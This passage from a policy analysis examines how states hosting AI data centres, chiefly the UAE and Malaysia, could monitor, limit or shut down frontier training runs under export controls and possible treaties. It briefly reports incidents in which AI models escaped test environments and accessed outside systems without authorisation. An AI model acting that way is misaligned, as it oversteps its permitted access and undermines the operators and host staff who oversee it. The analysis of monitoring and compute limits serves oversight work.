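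This argument is stronger for an agreement between rivals than for today's American controls. The United States can watch its own companies' machines in Abu Dhabi with little Emirati help. China would not trust American assurances about those machines, so it would want its own inspectors or neutral ones, who would need Emirati permission.

A more sceptical view is that hosts are junior partners. Mohammed Soliman favours the American chip deals, but parts of his January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute support this view. He expects the Gulf to stay "anchored to the American technology stack" as it grows. He also warns that advanced chips are soon surpassed by better ones, so slow deliveries can ruin an investment. The United States can therefore put pressure on a host merely by delaying chips.

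A host remains dependent after the chips are delivered, because Nvidia's chips need Nvidia's software and large clusters break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, many of them caused by faulty chips or memory. If a host were cut off from spare parts, its cluster would shrink, and it would have trouble finding an alternative to Nvidia. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has an interest in the matter, thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and software, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

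Other critics fear that host states will weaken safety by offering fast permits and light rules to any laboratory that asks. Even a laboratory's threat to move could persuade its home government to relax its own rules. As a possible remedy, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation certify countries, rather than companies, as having adequate AI oversight. Other countries would then refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling them chips.

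Saudi Arabia's draft law on data embassies would let foreign law govern some data centres on Saudi soil, which might raise concern that host states could undercut stricter safety rules elsewhere. A host can do this only if its competitors' rules are stricter, and American federal rules currently are not. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that in November 2026 President Trump said he opposed "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI" (super intelligence, or AI) and would not allow them. Light rules abroad would become much more attractive if the United States adopted strict ones.

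The most hopeful view is that these states can persuade governments that distrust both Washington and Beijing to accept AI safety rules. Jared Cohen of Goldman Sachs popularised the term "geopolitical swing states" in 2023 for countries with enough wealth or strategic value to choose their partners issue by issue. Applied to AI safety, the idea would give a role to the UAE, which is due to host the 2028 AI summit, and to Indonesia, which has joined China's AI organisation but also attends Western-led summits. Pakistan might accept a limit on AI training if such countries proposed it, but reject the same limit from the great powers as an attempt to form a cartel.

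One obstacle to host states' influence is that the United States and China have been talking directly, without intermediaries. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, by Bessent's account, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should be involved in any major military operation. Trump also said that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI, though they had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

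These talks may fail, and a bridge-builder could still be useful if they do. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) appeared only a week after the September agreement. The United States also dislikes global institutions in which smaller countries have a vote. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents "the rejection of global governance" as part of the American message to other countries.

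### What a host can observe and control

Electricity is the easiest thing for a host to monitor, because the grid operator would notice a 200-megawatt draw. The pattern of use also gives clues about whether a cluster is training a model or serving users. A long training run keeps a cluster near full power for weeks, with brief dips when the system saves its progress, while chatbot demand rises and falls with the time of day. But an operator can fill quiet hours with other work, and many developers now train models by having them generate huge numbers of answers and learn from the best, which looks a lot like serving users.

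A host can count chips by keeping import records and sending inspectors to compare serial numbers. It can also check a chip's location remotely by having a trusted server send the chip a message and time the signed reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. That would show that a chip registered in Johor had not gone to mainland China, but it would not reveal who was renting the chip.

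To learn who is using the computing it hosts, a state can require data centre operators to identify their tenants and the tenants' owners. This is only as reliable as the records the operators collect, since a laboratory can rent through a shell company.

A host state can calculate the most computation a site could have done by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours they ran. It cannot tell from this what the computation was for, because a model that designs medicines and one that hacks into power stations can use the same chips for the same time at the same power. A laboratory can also split a computation between Texas and Abu Dhabi, so that neither government sees the total unless they compare records.

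In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way around some of these problems. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the laboratory would keep a record of the training. Inspectors could later rerun small parts of the recorded training and check that the results matched the snapshots. The laboratory would not have to reveal its work to the host, but it would have to cooperate, and the chips would need tamper-proof firmware.

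The host can stop a computing run more easily than it can understand it. It can cut the electricity, disconnect the site from the internet, bar staff from the building or cancel a lease. These powers could matter in an emergency. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). If this happened in Abu Dhabi, staff at Khazna could shut the site down even if the laboratory had lost control of the model. But someone would have to alert them in time, and a shutdown would not affect weights that had already been copied to another country.

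### How long a very large training run would take

Suppose governments agreed to limit training runs to 10^27 operations, nearly 50 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The time a cluster needs to reach the limit is:

training time = operations ÷ (H100-equivalents × 1.979 × 10^15 × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a cluster achieves in practice, and 40 per cent is a reasonable figure for a large run. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi should hold 253,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would do about 2 × 10^20 eight-bit operations a second and reach the limit in 58 days. Epoch AI projects a peak of 4 × 10^21 operations a second for the full gigawatt, which would reach the limit in about a week at the same utilisation.

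| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Full Stargate UAE (projected for 2028) | 2,021,000 | 7 days |
| DayOne site in Johor (October 2026) | 584,000 | 25 days |
| First 200 MW in Abu Dhabi (not yet running) | 253,000 | 58 days |
| Humain's 35,000 approved chips | About 90,000 | About 160 days |
| Kazakhstan's two state supercomputers | About 900 | About 44 years |

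These times assume that the whole cluster works on one model. They would double with 16-bit arithmetic, which many developers have used for training, because an H100 does it half as fast. An agreement would therefore have to specify how to count operations of different precision.

An agreement that left out Abu Dhabi would have a large gap. At its full gigawatt, the site there could complete about 50 forbidden training runs a year, or train a single model with ten times the permitted amount of computing in 72 days. Including Johor is more urgent because its site is already running, while leaving out Kazakhstan would hardly matter.

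Inspectors would also have to check sites much smaller than the giant campuses. A laboratory could reach 10^27 operations in a year with about 40,000 H100-equivalents. At the number of chips per megawatt expected in the first Abu Dhabi buildings, these would need 32 megawatts, less than a sixth of the power planned for the first phase there. Malaysia has many buildings of that size.

### If the United States and China agreed a limit

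A useful test of host states' influence is a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China ban any training run above 10^27 operations unless both approve it, and ask every country with large clusters to join. Hosts should matter most in this situation, though Trump's remarks about regulation make it unlikely soon.

| | UAE | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | Every cluster above about 40,000 H100-equivalents, including military ones | The same, for private clusters whose tenants the government often does not know |
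| Permit | Foreign inspectors, some of them Chinese, near an air base that American troops use | Foreign inspectors in commercial buildings shared by competing companies |
| Enforce | A new law binding OpenAI, G42 and MBZUAI | A new law binding foreign laboratories and their landlords |
| Possible gain from refusing | Freedom to train its own large models while its chips last | Rent from laboratories that want to avoid the limit |
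| Likely loss from refusing | New American chips, and with them most of the campus | Chip licences, bank loans and its biggest tenants |

The UAE would find inspection the hardest part to accept. Its armed forces can now import advanced chips without a licence, and their data may end up in mountain sites. An agreement would be easy to evade unless it covered military chips, but covering them would open defence sites to Chinese officials, which the United States might oppose even more than the UAE.

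The UAE could ask for protection in return. India and Pakistan, which have fought several times, agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. Iran has already hit the UAE's data centres, so a similar agreement covering declared data centres would be valuable to the UAE, but only if Iran joined.

The limit would not restrict the UAE's own developers for now, since the main training of all six K2 Horizon models used less than 1 per cent of it.

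Malaysia would find it hardest to make an accurate declaration. It has no import licences or tenant disclosures to draw on, so it would first have to find out what chips it had. The proposed AI Governance Bill could help if it made landlords report their chips and tenants, but its current definitions may not cover them. But Malaysia already has both American and Chinese tenants, and there is no foreign military base next to its largest site, so inspectors from both countries might be easier to admit to Johor than to Abu Dhabi.

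On paper, either state could demand a lot before signing. If Malaysia refused to sign, the Johor site could complete 14 forbidden runs a year on chips it already has. In practice, most laboratories able to use such a run are American or Chinese, and their own governments would have banned them from doing so. Malaysia would need a tenant from a third country, or one willing to break its own country's law.

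The UAE has a better bargaining position because its own institute can train large models from scratch. If the UAE refused the limit, the institute could still use the machines, provided the UAE owned them. OpenAI, as an American company, would be bound by the limit wherever it worked. This is one reason chip ownership matters for safety agreements as well as for business. If G42 becomes American by the April 2027 deadline, the United States could apply the limit to G42 directly, and the UAE would have much less to withhold.

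Any such advantage would also shrink with time. A host outside the agreement would get no new American chips, and the United States would presumably press other suppliers to refuse too. The host's existing chips would wear out within a few years. A host would therefore do best to ask for a seat on the inspecting body, or for guaranteed chip deliveries, before the two great powers finished negotiating.

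### Which terms hosts have actually changed

Negotiations so far have mostly gone as the junior-partner argument predicts. G42 cut its Chinese ties and accepted audits and American monitoring, and BIS then told it to become American. BIS imposed the November 2026 rule on Malaysia without negotiating with it first.

Hosts have won some concessions. The UAE went from a one-off approval for 35,000 chips to standing permission for its government to import them, although the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not cite the value of the data centres among its reasons. Even this permission is not secure, because BIS issued the rule without advance notice or public comment and could change the terms just as quickly. The Federal Register text attributes the exemption from those steps to export-control law.

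Qatar obtained chips for its state-owned company, Qai, with no known demand that the company become American. That suggests G42's ownership condition was negotiable. If BIS extends G42's approval in April 2027 without a sale, the UAE will have changed a term that the United States put in writing.

Malaysia temporarily softened a restriction by keeping its July 2025 directive on chip exports narrow, but 16 months later the US Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with Chinese customers through its own rule.

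These terms all concern who may buy, own or rent chips. No host is known to have asked to limit what an approved tenant may train, or for the right to see its safety tests. Such a term could exist in secret, since the security and reporting requirements attached to the approvals for G42 and Humain were still unpublished when Soliman wrote his memo. He urged the Commerce Department to release them, but his concern was physical security, cyber security and leaks to restricted countries.

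Some evidence also supports the fear that companies will move computing to avoid rules. ByteDance rented chips in Malaysia that it could not legally import into China. This avoided an export control rather than a safety rule, but a company willing to move its work to avoid one could do the same to avoid the other. No laboratory is yet known to have moved work to the Gulf or South-east Asia to avoid safety testing, perhaps because so few tests are binding.

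### How American proposals would reach data centres abroad

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, would reach other countries through the companies. Its signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino, the accord requires four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

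- Internal controls must track a model's capabilities and alignment, including biological, chemical and hacking risks.
- An internal team must check that the controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator must check them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board must receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems.

These promises cover companies and their models, so OpenAI should apply them in Abu Dhabi as it would in Texas. The auditor might need to visit the campus but would report to OpenAI's board, and nothing in the four layers entitles the Emirati government to a copy of the report. It is also unclear who would be responsible for the building. Oracle, which is supposed to help operate Stargate UAE, did not sign, and Microsoft, Amazon and G42 didn't either. In Malaysia, the accord would not cover ByteDance or any other Chinese tenant.

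The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, which means that a company could ignore it abroad as freely as at home.

*People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 proposal by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, goes further. It calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people." The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

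To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A model that gave every correct token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower score.

Whether an agreement limits operations or capability matters a great deal to host states. They can help check a limit on operations, because operations need chips and electricity on their territory. But they cannot work out a model's perplexity from its electricity use, because measuring it requires running the model on a test text, which only the laboratory, or an evaluator it lets in, can do. A limit on capability is arguably closer to what people fear, since better methods let developers get more from the same number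 of operations. But it would remove the one thing that makes hosts useful to inspectors, unless the agreement also tracked compute to find laboratories that had not declared their models.

OpenAI's proposal sets no initial limit, does not say who would check compliance and gives no penalty for breaking the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In one example of restraint, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and said the pause had "a real competitive cost". A company can extend such a pause to every country where it rents chips, or end it, without asking any host state.

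An earlier proposal leaves more room for other governments. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, recommends common measurements and incident-reporting procedures, along with national standards that complement international ones. It wants the United States to lead this work. The UAE or Malaysia could reasonably ask to receive any incident report about a model trained on its territory. The people who control the power supply and the network would then know when they might need to act, without the state needing access to the model's weights.

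The United States could also make the accord's promises binding abroad without a treaty. BIS could require every company on its approved list for the UAE, and every licence holder in Malaysia, to undergo the outside audits that the six companies accepted voluntarily. G42 and DayOne would then have to meet an American safety standard or lose access to new chips, even if their own governments had not required it.
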